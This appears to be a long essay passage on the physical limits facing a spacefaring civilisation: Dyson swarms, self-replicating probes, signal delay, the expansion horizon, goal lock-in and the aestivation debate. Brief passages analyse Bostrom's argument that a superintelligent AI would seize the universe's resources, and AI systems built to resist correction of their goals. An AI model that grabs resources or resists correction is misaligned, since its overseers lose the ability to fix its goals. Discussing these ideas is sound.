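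The proposed power source is a Dyson swarm, a large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built from Mercury. Unlike a solid shell, a swarm can be made from weak, ordinary materials, because no large forces act on small objects in their own orbits. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would cover it with 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough, since a mirror can be a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame.

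The swarm's growth rate depends on how much rock each collector's power can lift. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collector catches about 9 billion watts, which on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions is enough to lift 33 kilograms of rock from the planet each second. A year of lifting at that rate provides enough material for about 130 square kilometres of new collector. The total area doubles only every eight or nine months, because each batch of rock takes five years to process and put in place.

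On these figures a full swarm takes about 40 years, which is close to the paper's estimate of 31 years for dismantling the planet plus five years for processing the last rock. If the miners lifted only a tenth as much rock for each square kilometre of collector, the swarm would take about 65 years. A large error in the energy figures would thus delay the swarm by a few decades. An error in the assumption of full automation would matter far more, because without full automation the growth might never start.

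### The probes

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself from what it finds. Nobody has built one, so Armstrong and Sandberg considered a range of masses. Robert Freitas's cautious 1980 design had a 500-tonne replicator that would take 500 years to copy itself. At the other extreme, a bacterium that weighs less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself, and an acorn of about one gram uses sunlight to grow into a large tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams, including robot arms and the AI to run them. Storing the instructions is not a problem, since DNA holds about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram.

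Magnetic launchers or lasers near the Sun would launch the probe, so it needs no engine for departure. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the energy put into the launchers or lasers ends up in the probe. Once the probe is moving, reaching a distant galaxy takes no more energy than reaching a near one, so they propose sending a probe directly to every galaxy instead of hopping from one to the next. After landing, the replicator would build a new swarm and send probes to the stars around it. Two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star in the galaxy.

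Stopping is harder, because the probe has to carry its own fuel and slow that fuel down too until it burns, which makes the starting mass grow exponentially. To stop from a speed v, a rocket with exhaust speed u must start with exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)] times its final mass, where c is the speed of light. For speeds well below c, that is roughly e^(v/u). Armstrong and Sandberg put the exhaust speed at 4% of light speed for nuclear fission, 8.4% for fusion and 57% for antimatter. At those exhaust speeds, stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes 31 tonnes with fission, 20 kilograms with fusion or 79 grams with antimatter. From 99% of light speed, the fission rocket would weigh more than all the Sun's planets combined, while the antimatter rocket would weigh 3.2 kilograms.

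They matched each fuel to a speed from which it could slow a probe down. A probe also slows down as it coasts, so they included one with no rocket, for galaxies so distant that it would arrive slowly.

| Launch speed | Brakes | Launch mass | Furthest reach, billion light years | Galaxies within reach | Share of the galaxies light could reach | Swarm's full output needed, 30-gram replicator | The same, 500-tonne replicator |
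|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 2% | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 12% | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 64% | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| 99% | None | 1 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 64% | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The energy covers every probe, including spares, and assumes that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into useful power. The galaxy counts include only bright galaxies, which is why 4.13 billion is much smaller than Ord's 20 billion. The shares compare each probe with light using the same 2013 expansion figures, which differ slightly from current ones and put the limit for light at about 15.5 billion light years.

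### Why slower probes reach so few galaxies

In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, a probe travelling at half the speed of light reaches about a fiftieth of the galaxies that light could. The number of galaxies within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance, so a probe that got half as far as light would reach an eighth of them. The probe in the calculation therefore gets less than half as far as light.

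A probe coasting away from our galaxy slows down relative to the galaxies around it, because the farther it goes, the faster those galaxies are receding from us. Its momentum relative to them falls in proportion to 1/a, where a is the scale factor of the universe. When distances have doubled, about 11 billion years from now, a probe launched today will have half its original momentum. A probe that started at 50% of light speed will then be moving at 28%, while one that started at 99% will still be moving at 96%, because near light speed a large change in momentum changes speed very little.

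A probe could avoid this loss by stopping along the way and speeding up again. Ord shows that a traveller who keeps up a constant fraction of light speed reaches exactly that fraction of the distance light reaches. At 50%, it would reach seven times as many galaxies as a coasting probe. But it would have to stop and refuel many times, and each stop requires a working replicator and a new launcher.

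The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* suggests that probes could instead collect material and copy themselves in flight. A fleet would then arrive across a galaxy at once, whereas a single replicator needs tens of thousands of years to spread through one. A commenter objected that the probe must first accelerate any material to its own speed, which takes a huge amount of energy. The poster agreed but expected refuelling to be rare enough to keep the average speed above 90% of light speed. Nobody has worked out a design, so this is more speculative than Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme.

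Over billions of years, the extra momentum from launching a probe at 99.9% of light speed instead of 99% makes a real difference. By the 1/a rule, the faster probe would get about a tenth further and reach a third more galaxies, for 3.5 times the launch energy per kilogram. The same commenter thought the gain would be very small, which is right for a short trip. Neither probe could pass the limit for light.

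### Dust

Armstrong and Sandberg think dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram, roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, hits with the energy of a grenade. They assume the probe can survive anything smaller and repair the damage. A probe with cross-section A, travelling a distance d through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, meets dAρ of them on average, and its chance of meeting none is e^(−dAρ). For the longest trips at 99% of light speed, they find a survival chance of about one in 31, so they launch 40 probes at each galaxy. Slower probes can survive larger grains and do not travel as far, so two per galaxy are enough.

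Sending 40 probes to the greatest distances leaves about a 27% chance that none gets through, because each has only a one-in-31 chance. A 99% chance that at least one gets through would take about 140 probes. This would raise the launch energy three or four times, which is feasible.

The density of the dust matters much more, because the number of probes needed grows exponentially with it. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the longest trips would need more than 10^14 probes for each one that arrived. Travel beyond the Local Group would still be easier than Armstrong and Sandberg suggest when they call it "problematic", because by their own formula a galaxy 1.3 billion light years away, a tenth of the maximum distance, would need the same 31 probes per arrival. They probably also overestimated the danger, since their density comes from an upper limit on intergalactic dust, and most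 models contain few grains larger than a thousandth of a millimetre.

They are less cautious about the probe's shape, giving every probe a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. A 35-tonne load of uranium that thin would be about 18 kilometres long. A thicker probe would hit more dust, but a 35-tonne craft should also withstand much more than a grenade, and it could send a light shield ahead to break up the dust grains.

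### Fuel and the size of the replicator

Small changes in rocket efficiency cause large changes in mass, again because the relationship is exponential. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the fission rocket gets 90% of the possible energy from its uranium, while designs for present-day reactors could get a little over half. At 50%, a probe launched at half the speed of light would need to weigh about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31, and the swarm would need about two days instead of half an hour to launch all the probes.

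The estimate also leaves out the problem of keeping fuel usable throughout the trip. Half of any supply of uranium-235 decays every 704 million years. At half the speed of light, a trip of one billion light years takes more than two billion years, which would leave less than a fifth of the uranium, and nearly all of the 116 million galaxies are further away than that. A probe could carry thorium, which decays twenty times more slowly, and convert it into usable uranium before braking, but it would need extra machinery. The fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, and half of any tritium decays in 12 years. Replacing the tritium with helium-3, which is stable, would release about the same energy. Antimatter doesn't decay, but the probe would have to keep it from touching ordinary matter for billions of years.

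The replicator's 30-gram mass is the most speculative number. With Freitas's figure of 500 tonnes, the launch energy rises to between about 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's full output. Even in 11,400 years, only about two millionths of the affectable universe would become unreachable. But braking a 500-tonne replicator from half the speed of light with fission takes about 500 million tonnes of fuel, so 230 million probes would need some 40,000 times all the uranium that Armstrong and Sandberg expect Mercury to contain.

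A civilisation with heavy replicators would therefore need fusion or a way to brake without fuel. One candidate is a magnetic sail, which would slow the probe by dragging against the target galaxy's magnetic field. Armstrong and Sandberg left out fuel-free braking to keep their estimate conservative. The civilisation could also send far fewer probes by aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there. Armstrong and Sandberg think this would cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

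Even if nobody solved the problems of fast travel, a slow probe could still cross our galaxy. At 1% of the speed of light, the trip would take about 10 million years. In that time, 0.2% of the affectable universe would pass out of reach. Leaving the galaxy from the Earth's position takes about 0.2% of light speed, or 600 kilometres per second. That is about 35 times the speed of Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft.

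## How signal delay limits central control

A probe in another galaxy can report back no faster than light, so whoever launched it has less control over it the further it goes. The same problem already affects computers. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so in a chip that takes three billion steps per second, a signal can travel at most 10 centimetres per step. If a step needs a result from further away, the chip has to wait or do other work.

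### Inside one machine

Doing other work while waiting for a signal means computing in parallel, which only some problems allow. A thousand processors can add up a billion numbers by taking a million each, but they can't split up a chain of a billion steps in which each step needs the previous step's result.

Lloyd measures how parallel a computer has to be by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time a bit takes to flip. For a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, the ratio is about 10^10, so each bit could flip ten billion times while a signal crossed 10 centimetres. Compressing the computer shortens the crossing time, but the ratio stays above one until the computer collapses into a black hole.

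If each computing step takes the same time, a signal needs ten times as many steps to cross a machine ten times as wide. In the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Anders Sandberg considers a spherical computer the size of a planet. At the speed of light, c, a signal takes at most 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R, and 36R/(35c) on average to travel between two random points. For a sphere as big as Jupiter, that is 0.47 seconds at most and 0.24 seconds on average.

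Sandberg points out that such a delay matters only relative to how fast the parts work. In the human brain, signals take up to 100 milliseconds to arrive and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the slowest signals take about ten firing cycles. A machine with the same ratio and a billion steps per second could be no more than three metres across. A Jupiter-sized machine would have to slow its parts to about 20 steps per second to keep that ratio. Physics doesn't require a mind to have the brain's ratio, but a planet-sized computer with fast parts would probably work more like a large organisation than like one mind.

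Builders of AI data centres already have to plan around the speed of light, which Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls "a key bottleneck". Microsoft gave its data centre near Atlanta two storeys to shorten the cables between racks of chips. It has also linked that site to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometres away. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a message between the two sites takes at least 5 milliseconds, enough time for a chip to take millions of steps.

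One way to train a single AI model across such distances is a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of a newer version on a model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), with training spread over four regions of the United States. It needed 236 times less bandwidth than keeping the copies constantly in step, and the finished model was as good as one trained in a single data centre. The copies drift apart until they are combined. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), combining them makes them identical again, and ignoring a failed attempt to combine them can make training unstable.

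### From the Moon to the far side of the galaxy

Beyond Earth, signal delays quickly become too long for a central controller to direct a machine step by step. The last column of this table assumes a machine that takes a billion steps per second.

| Signal path | One-way delay | Steps before a reply arrives |
|---|---|---|
| One metre | 3 nanoseconds | 7 |
| Atlanta to Wisconsin, by fibre | 5 milliseconds | 10 million |
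| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 billion |
| Earth to Mars, on average | 12.5 minutes | 1.5 trillion |
| Earth to Voyager 1 | 1 day | 170 trillion |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 3 × 10^17 |
| Across the galaxy's disc | 100,000 years | 6 × 10^21 |

Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026 (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). NASA's engineers now need about two days to confirm that a command has worked. They generally wait for this confirmation before sending more commands, so fixing a fault is slow.

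Signals between Earth and Mars are delayed by about twenty minutes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so NASA leaves some driving decisions to the rover. For 28 years human planners have plotted each route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the whole plan at once. The rover then chooses its exact path between the waypoints. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude chose the waypoints for two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers tested Claude's plan on a virtual copy of the rover before sending it from Earth. For these drives, the AI replaced the human planners but didn't move any more of the decisions to Mars.

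Because no signal travels faster than light, a capital could not respond to a rebellion 50,000 light years away until at least 100,000 years after it began. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), the physicist Frank Tipler claims that the speed of light makes a galaxy-wide government impossible, but it doesn't rule out a government that sets the rules in advance and leaves local officials to enforce them. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, and for much of that time a letter to Madrid and its reply took a year or more. But Spain's officials could expect an answer within their lifetimes, while a galactic government would need officials who stayed loyal for tens of thousands of years without one.

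### Olson's limit on conversation

A reply sent within the galaxy always arrives eventually, but the expansion of space can prevent a reply between distant galaxies from ever arriving. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculated how many messages a distant colony could exchange with its home galaxy before the end of time.

Olson treats the radius of the affectable universe, 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. Anything that takes time uses up the comoving distance that light could have covered meanwhile. Suppose settlers spread out from home in all directions at an average speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light. When they reach a galaxy at distance R, light could have covered R/v. Each message between that galaxy and home then uses up another R. If the colony writes first and the two sides take turns, they can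 exchange n messages only if

R/v + nR ≤ 16.6 billion light years.

If D is the 16.6 billion light years and v is the settlers' speed as a fraction of light speed, the furthest colony that can exchange n messages with home is at a distance of vD/(1 + nv). With n = 0 this is vD, the furthest the settlers will ever reach. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the fraction of the final territory that can exchange at least n messages with home is 1/(1 + nv)³.

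Setting n = 1 gives the share that can send at least one signal home. This share is half when 1 + v is the cube root of 2, or v ≈ 0.26. As v nears the speed of light, the share falls to about one-eighth, and no signal from the rest ever reaches home.

| Speed of expansion | Furthest colony, billion light years | Furthest colony that can signal home | Share that can never signal home | Share that can signal home and get a reply |
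|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.7 | 1.5 | 25% | 58% |
| 26% | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70% | 13% |
| 99% | 16.4 | 8.3 | 87% | 4% |

Faster expansion brings more colonies into contact with home, but it also creates many more that are out of contact.

The home civilization can also send messages to colonies too distant for their replies ever to reach it. Light from home outruns the settlers, so every colony can receive messages sent early enough. Home could broadcast laws to the whole territory on the day the first ship left, but it could never learn whether the most distant colonies obeyed them or even existed.

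Closer colonies can communicate with us for longer, but not forever. A colony in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, is about 6 million light years away and could exchange around 2,770 messages with us in all of future time, enough for fewer than 1,400 questions with answers. A colony in the IC 342 group, at 11 million light years, could exchange about 1,510 messages, and one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million, about 70. The expansion of space sets no limit on messages within the Local Group.

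The derivation doesn't depend on what the settlers want, but both the budget and the affectable universe would be larger if dark energy faded.

### Agents that care only about home

Olson applies the result to an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI whose goals concern only a small region, such as its home planet, would still have reasons to gather resources from the rest of the universe. It could use them to build computers that work out better ways to run the home region, or to build stronger defences around it. Each extra galaxy might help only slightly, but sending probes would also come to take fewer resources, so the expansion could continue indefinitely.

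Olson points out that such an agent gains nothing from colonies too far away to signal home, because the results of their calculations can never reach the home planet. These colonies are useless for defence too, because an attacker setting out from there after the settlers arrive could never reach home either. Launching a probe always uses some resources, so the agent should not settle beyond that distance. Up to seven-eighths of the territory it could have settled is worthless to it.

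The useful region is even smaller for an agent that wants materials as well as information. Settlers take time R/v to travel a distance R at speed v, and matter sent back at the same speed takes another R/v, so R can be at most half the distance the settlers could eventually reach. The region therefore has an eighth of the volume they could reach, whatever the speed. A colony at its edge would have no time to gather materials to send back.

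Two considerations weaken this conclusion. An eighth of the affectable universe still contains about 2.5 billion galaxies, so by Bostrom's argument an agent with purely local goals could still expand very far. Also, the benefit of more distant colonies is exactly zero only if the agent is certain that dark energy will stay constant. An agent that thought dark energy might fade would expect some small return from those colonies, and might launch probes anyway if they took few enough resources.

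For agents with other goals, the horizon may matter less or in a different way. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković compare two such goals. If a civilisation values knowledge that all its members share, expanding far beyond a supercluster of galaxies is worth much less to it, but if it values the happiness or beauty of the beings in each place, expanding is still worthwhile even if nobody at home ever hears of them. Olson compares the second attitude to caring about great-great-grandchildren whom we will never meet.

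### Control by copied goals

A home civilization that can't send timely orders can try to send colonists that already share its goals. The most detailed case that this could work is *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on Forethought's website. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals without losing any information. They also argue that it would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

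The claim about preserving information is well supported, because digital copies can be exact and errors can be made as rare as anyone likes. Olson cites a common estimate that a human brain holds hundreds of terabytes, which would fit in a few milligrams of DNA at the densities now achievable. Suppose a colony stores 500 terabytes this way, keeps 101 copies of every bit and compares them once a year, and each copy has a 1% chance of flipping between checks. A majority vote gets a bit wrong only if at least 51 of its copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 10^-73. Over a trillion years, the chance of even one wrong bit in the record is less than one in 10^45. All the copies together would weigh less than a gram. By Landauer's principle, clearing the errors after each check would release at least a ten-thousandth of a joule of heat at room temperature, which is negligible.

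This arithmetic assumes that copies fail independently. A single supernova or design flaw could destroy or corrupt all of them at once, so a careful colony would spread its copies over several star systems and accept a delay of years in comparing them. The comparison wouldn't require contact with the home galaxy, so the horizon wouldn't prevent it. Olson's earlier paper, *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), also sees no fundamental barrier to protecting a probe's instructions from random mutation.

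A perfect record of a goal doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, though, and here the argument depends on AI design instead of physics. Something has to apply the record to situations its writers didn't foresee. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing whole minds that hold the goals, so that a colony can start a fresh copy and ask it about hard cases. A colony could also reset its AI systems to an earlier state if their values began to drift.

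Resetting a system to an earlier state also erases what it has learned since. Ideally, its knowledge could be updated while its goals stayed fixed, but today's neural networks store both in the same parameters, and nobody has a reliable way to reset one without affecting the other. The copies in a DiLoCo training run start out identical and have the same objective, yet they still drift apart because each trains on different data. They can be synchronized regularly to correct this, but colonies on opposite sides of a horizon never can.

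Exact copying also preserves mistakes, so if the designers specify a goal badly, every colony inherits the error. Home could send a correction to colonies still within reach, but a system built to resist any change to its goals might reject it. Stronger protection against drift therefore makes it more important to get the original goal right.

Expansion itself needs much less stability. Olson notes that it would continue forever if each newly settled galaxy found its own reasons to settle the nearest empty ones. Goals could change completely along the way as long as each new society still saw some value in the next step. Stopping is harder to guarantee. An agent that cares only about its home region would want its colonies to stop at the distance where they can no longer signal home, and every colony near that edge would have to keep to the plan for billions of years. If one changed its mind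 and sent probes further out, no news of them would ever reach home.

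## Whether a civilisation should wait for a colder universe

A civilisation that has spread as far as it can or wants to still has to decide when to use the resources it has gathered. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so the same energy can erase more bits in colder surroundings, and the universe is getting colder. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković conclude that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather its resources, shut down and wait. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. They hypothesise that older alien civilisations are already aestivating, which would explain why we see none.

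### The case for waiting

The radiation left over from the Big Bang fills space and now has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, which halves every time cosmic distances double. It will stop falling in about 1.4 trillion years at 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, a floor set by the radiation that accelerating expansion produces. Energy saved until then could erase 10^30 times as many bits as it could today. By this estimate, the Earth's mass-energy could erase about a hundred times as many bits then as the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could now. The floor also means that a waiting civilisation has a time to start computing. If the sky kept cooling for ever, waiting longer would always look better, and the civilisation would never compute anything.

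Reversible computing doesn't remove the incentive, because even a reversible computer has to erase the records of its errors.

In practice the gain is smaller than 10^30, because a computer heats itself as it runs. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković consider a civilisation spread over a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of about 160 million light years. Running on one watt, it would settle at about 3 × 10^-11 kelvin, far above the floor. Cutting the power by a factor of 10,000 would make it ten times colder, so the same energy would erase ten times as many bits. But near the floor, a body that size radiates so slowly that shedding the heat from one erased bit takes about 10^17 years. Their more realistic version runs at 10^-8 kelvin. Below that temperature, bits flip mainly through quantum tunnelling, and further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable. This version gains a factor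 of about 300 million, and the sky will be cold enough for it in around 270 billion years.

### One bit for one bit

Charles Bennett, who showed how to compute without erasing, replied in 2019 with Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel. They argue that the hypothesis counts the wrong resource. The entropy from an erased bit can go into anything that isn't already as disordered as it could be, not only into the sky, as the hypothesis assumes.

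An engine running between an insulated litre of water at 80 °C and another at 20 °C produces work as heat flows from hot to cold. The work drives a device that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cooler litre. No energy leaves the water, and the process stops when both litres reach 50 °C. By then the water's entropy has risen by about 36 joules per kelvin, enough for about 4 × 10^24 erasures. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so if the insulation held, the same water would erase the same number of bits a trillion years from now.

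In general, one bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, at any temperature or time. The original argument for waiting would work if a civilisation could store energy only in things like an ideal raised weight, which can do plenty of work but has almost no internal states to hold disorder. Today's universe has many other energy stores, since stars are far hotter than the gas around them and most hydrogen has never fused.

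### When waiting does pay

Once both litres are at 50 °C, the only difference left to exploit is the one between the water and the sky, and here a colder sky really does help. Suppose a body has heat capacity C, meaning that it gives up C joules for every kelvin it cools. An engine between the body at temperature T′ and a sky at temperature T can turn at most a fraction 1 − T/T′ of that heat into work, and the fraction shrinks as the body cools. Let r be the body's starting temperature divided by the sky's. Adding up the work until the two are equal gives CT(r − 1 − ln r). Each erasure takes kT ln 2 of work, so the number of erasures is

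N = (C / k ln 2)(r − 1 − ln r).

In units of C / (k ln 2), a body ten times as hot as the sky yields 6.7, and one a hundred times as hot yields 94.4. Each further tenfold cooling of the sky multiplies the yield by roughly ten.

We can compare three ways of using a body at 27 kelvin while the sky cools from 2.7 kelvin to 0.27 kelvin, which will take about 40 billion years.

| Strategy | Erasures, in units of C / k ln 2 |
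|---|---|
| Start the engine now and keep it running as the sky cools | 6.7 |
| Run it once now and once more at the end | 13.4 |
| Wait, then run it once | 94.4 |

The first strategy gains almost nothing after its first run. The body stays barely warmer than the sky, so the engine turns almost none of the escaping heat into useful work. Ten runs, spaced so that the sky cools by the same proportion before each, would add only 0.29 units, and a hundred would add only 0.03.

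A civilisation gains no extra erasures by saving the temperature difference between the hot litre and the cold one. The formula gives 4 × 10^24 more bits for the two litres taken separately, at 80 °C and 20 °C, than for both at 50 °C. That is exactly the number that the engine between the litres had already erased. Each bit erased early leaves one fewer to erase later, so the lifetime total is the same. As Hanson puts it in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, there is no "penalty for early withdrawal".

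Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković are still right that most of the erasing would come late. When r is very large, N is close to the body's stored heat divided by kT ln 2. At the final temperature of the sky, the heat in those two litres could in principle erase around 10^59 bits, compared with the 4 × 10^24 erased early. A civilisation that wanted the largest total would do nearly all its computing in the far future, but it could keep computing in the meantime with almost no loss to that total. The serious mistake would be to let heat escape to the open sky while the sky was still warm.

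Bennett and colleagues therefore find a reason to sleep only once two conditions hold, both of which are a very long way off. The civilisation must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from wasting negentropy or leaking heat. It must also have used up every difference within that matter, so that all of it is at one temperature.

Some places may already be colder than the sky. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* mentions that a black hole a billion times as massive as the Sun is colder than the background radiation and will stay so for another 520 billion years. Its temperature is about 6 × 10^-17 kelvin. A civilisation that could dump its heat into one could erase about 4 × 10^16 times as many bits per joule as it can using today's sky, still far short of 10^30.

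Running a reversible computer slowly reduces its losses, but Hanson points out that anyone who plans to compute slowly should start as soon as possible.

Bennett and colleagues list weaknesses in their own reply. Their model treats the sky as an endless supply of heat radiation with a falling temperature, but a finite region of the real universe contains a finite number of photons. Insulation has limits, and atoms can't be divided indefinitely. If photons had any mass, even one a million billion times smaller than experiments can rule out, the radiation would stop behaving as the model assumes before it reached its final temperature. These problems could undermine the late bonus, on which the case for sleeping depends, but they don't affect the point about the two litres of water.

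### Sandberg's answers

The disagreement began before the hypothesis was published. In *for the fermi paradox fans* (2014), an email exchange, Hanson argued that free energy (energy available for work) can erase the same number of bits at a wide range of temperatures. Sandberg accepted that an ordered store could absorb erased bits, but suspected that making one would take more free energy now than in the far future. Hanson replied that negentropy is in general equivalent to a big memory filled with zeros, and that erasing a bit amounts to swapping it for one of those zeros. He saw less reason to wait, because the expansion of the universe doesn't change the maximum entropy a region can hold. He thought the strongest limit on timing came from huge black holes, which can absorb the most entropy but take a long time to build and exploit.

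The later paper kept a milder version of Sandberg's point, that making such a store presumably takes work unless a civilisation finds one ready-made. According to the 2019 reply, ready-made stores are everywhere. Sandberg confirmed that the reply summarised his argument fairly, but he, Armstrong and Ćirković seem never to have published a rebuttal.

Sandberg's later remarks are closer to Hanson's picture. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), he explains that a computer can swap an unwanted bit into empty memory without using energy until the memory fills up, and that correcting errors will probably use the most energy in the long run. Asked why we see no aliens, he answers that life rarely gets beyond single cells, so civilisations are very far apart. He doesn't mention sleepers. But he hasn't entirely dropped the idea of waiting. In his 2023 interview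 with 80,000 Hours, he wondered how someone could make a contract to be woken in a trillion years, when the universe was more to their liking, and trust the other side to honour it.

### What the sleepers would have to want

Even if the original physics had been right, it would have supported only the claim that civilisations with certain goals have an incentive to wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković discuss most of these goals, but the short version of their argument, that aliens sleep because the universe is cooling, leaves them out.

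Waiting makes sense only if the civilisation wants the largest possible total of computing, no matter when it happens. A civilisation that needs an answer by a certain date, perhaps to escape a danger, can't wait, and one with modest wants can satisfy them now. According to the paper, the argument about temperature also applies only to things whose value depends on computing.

A civilisation that waits must also care about the distant future almost exactly as much as the present. A 10^30-fold gain in computing over 1.4 trillion years averages only about one part in 20 billion per year, so a civilisation that valued next year's computing even one ten-billionth less than this year's would do better to start at once. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković reply that a sleeping civilisation doesn't experience the wait, so even a fairly impatient one might accept it.

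A civilisation that sleeps while it waits avoids boredom but can still be destroyed. If the chance of destruction were one in a billion each year, the chance of surviving 1.4 trillion years would be about 10^-608, far too small for a 10^30-fold gain from waiting to make up for. The paper cites a proof that a system has some chance of lasting for ever if it keeps adding backup copies at a slowly growing rate. Backups help less against an enemy that is looking for all of them.

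A sleeping civilisation must therefore have no rivals to fear, or be able to hold its territory while asleep. The paper suggests leaving automatic guards to stop younger civilisations from doing things like launching self-replicating probes. It is less definite about who would win a fight. Defenders already have their equipment in place. Attackers must haul theirs across space but can send more as word of the target spreads, so the outcome depends on how the resources needed and the resources available grow. Hanson thinks the civilisation would have to stay substantially active to watch for attacks and be ready to respond.

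Finally, its members must agree to wait, because any group that woke early could use up what the others were saving. The paper acknowledges that a single unusual civilisation, or a group within one, would be enough to spoil the explanation for why the sky looks empty.

### A reason to take matter early

The reply removes the reason to wait and gives a reason to hurry, because negentropy that nobody controls is being lost. Every second, the Sun's light carries away enough negentropy for about 10^49 bit erasures at the sky's present temperature. A civilisation that wanted to use as much negentropy as possible would want to stop such losses, or at least capture the light.

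A civilisation that could extract energy by feeding matter to black holes could let the stars shine while it waited and lose very little. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. Matter spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole can release up to 40% of its mass-energy, by Sandberg's figure in the 80,000 Hours interview. The civilisation would still face other losses. *Hidden universal expansion*, a forum post announcing the aestivation hypothesis, says that sleepers ought to have machines gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of their galaxies.

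Bennett and colleagues also find a use for matter that can't serve as fuel. A civilisation could build an insulated box from it and trap some of the background radiation inside. The cold box could then absorb entropy. Because its contents never mix with the open sky, the civilisation could reverse the transfer later and still benefit from a colder universe. It could keep building boxes until it ran out of matter, so even rock at the temperature of the sky would be useful.

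Building this would be very wasteful. A cubic metre of today's background radiation has a heat capacity of only about 6 × 10^-14 joules per kelvin. To match two litres of water, a box of this radiation would have to be about 500 kilometres across, and its walls would weigh far more than the water. Thermodynamics permits the trick in a simplified model, but a real civilisation would probably have better uses for its rock.

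The incentive also depends on the civilisation's goals. The civilisation must have a use for ever more negentropy, though not necessarily for computing. Bennett and colleagues say their argument applies equally to galaxy-scale art projects. The boxes also require patience, because they protect a bonus that arrives only in the far future. An impatient civilisation might still seize stars, but only to use them up sooner, and it wouldn't care about heat lost to the sky. Finally, the civilisation must not prefer to leave the matter as it is. Bennett and colleagues hope that even a civilisation that took everything else would keep a few stars and supernovae as public art. The uploaded humanity that Sandberg imagined living on solar panels in the Sahara would not need the other stars.

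## What scarcity implies for prices, wages and trade

A civilisation that uses a star's energy today cannot use that energy later, and one that turns a planet into solar collectors gives up the planet's other uses. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost. Time, land and chips have opportunity costs too.

Physical limits force trade-offs only on agents that want more than those limits allow. Suppose an AI wants to find prime numbers and cure diseases, and could always use more computing for both. Even with all the Sun's light, it would have to give up some primes to get more cures, however intelligent it was. An AI with one task that it can finish in a single data centre would not have to make such a trade-off.

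Finite resources also mean that not everything can become free, but we can't tell from this alone which prices will rise. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) considers an economy in which AI makes most goods very cheap while land, energy connections and specialised chips stay scarce. Rents on the scarce things rise exactly when people spend less in total on the automated goods. For example, suppose a household with $100 spends $60 on goods and $40 on rent, and the price of goods then halves. If it buys 50% more goods, it spends $45 on them and has $55 to bid for the same housing, so rents rise. If it buys three times as many, it spends $90 and has only $10 left for housing, so rents fall.

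### Comparative advantage

Some economists argue that people will always have work, because even a very capable AI has opportunity costs and will do better to leave some tasks to others. The idea goes back to David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain trade between countries.

Suppose an AI system can translate 100 pages or draw 20 designs in an hour, while a person can translate two pages or draw one design. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five pages of translation for each design it draws, while the person gives up only two. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in designs, meaning a lower opportunity cost. If they trade at four pages per design, both gain, because the person gets four pages for an hour's work instead of two, and the AI gives up four pages for a design instead of five.

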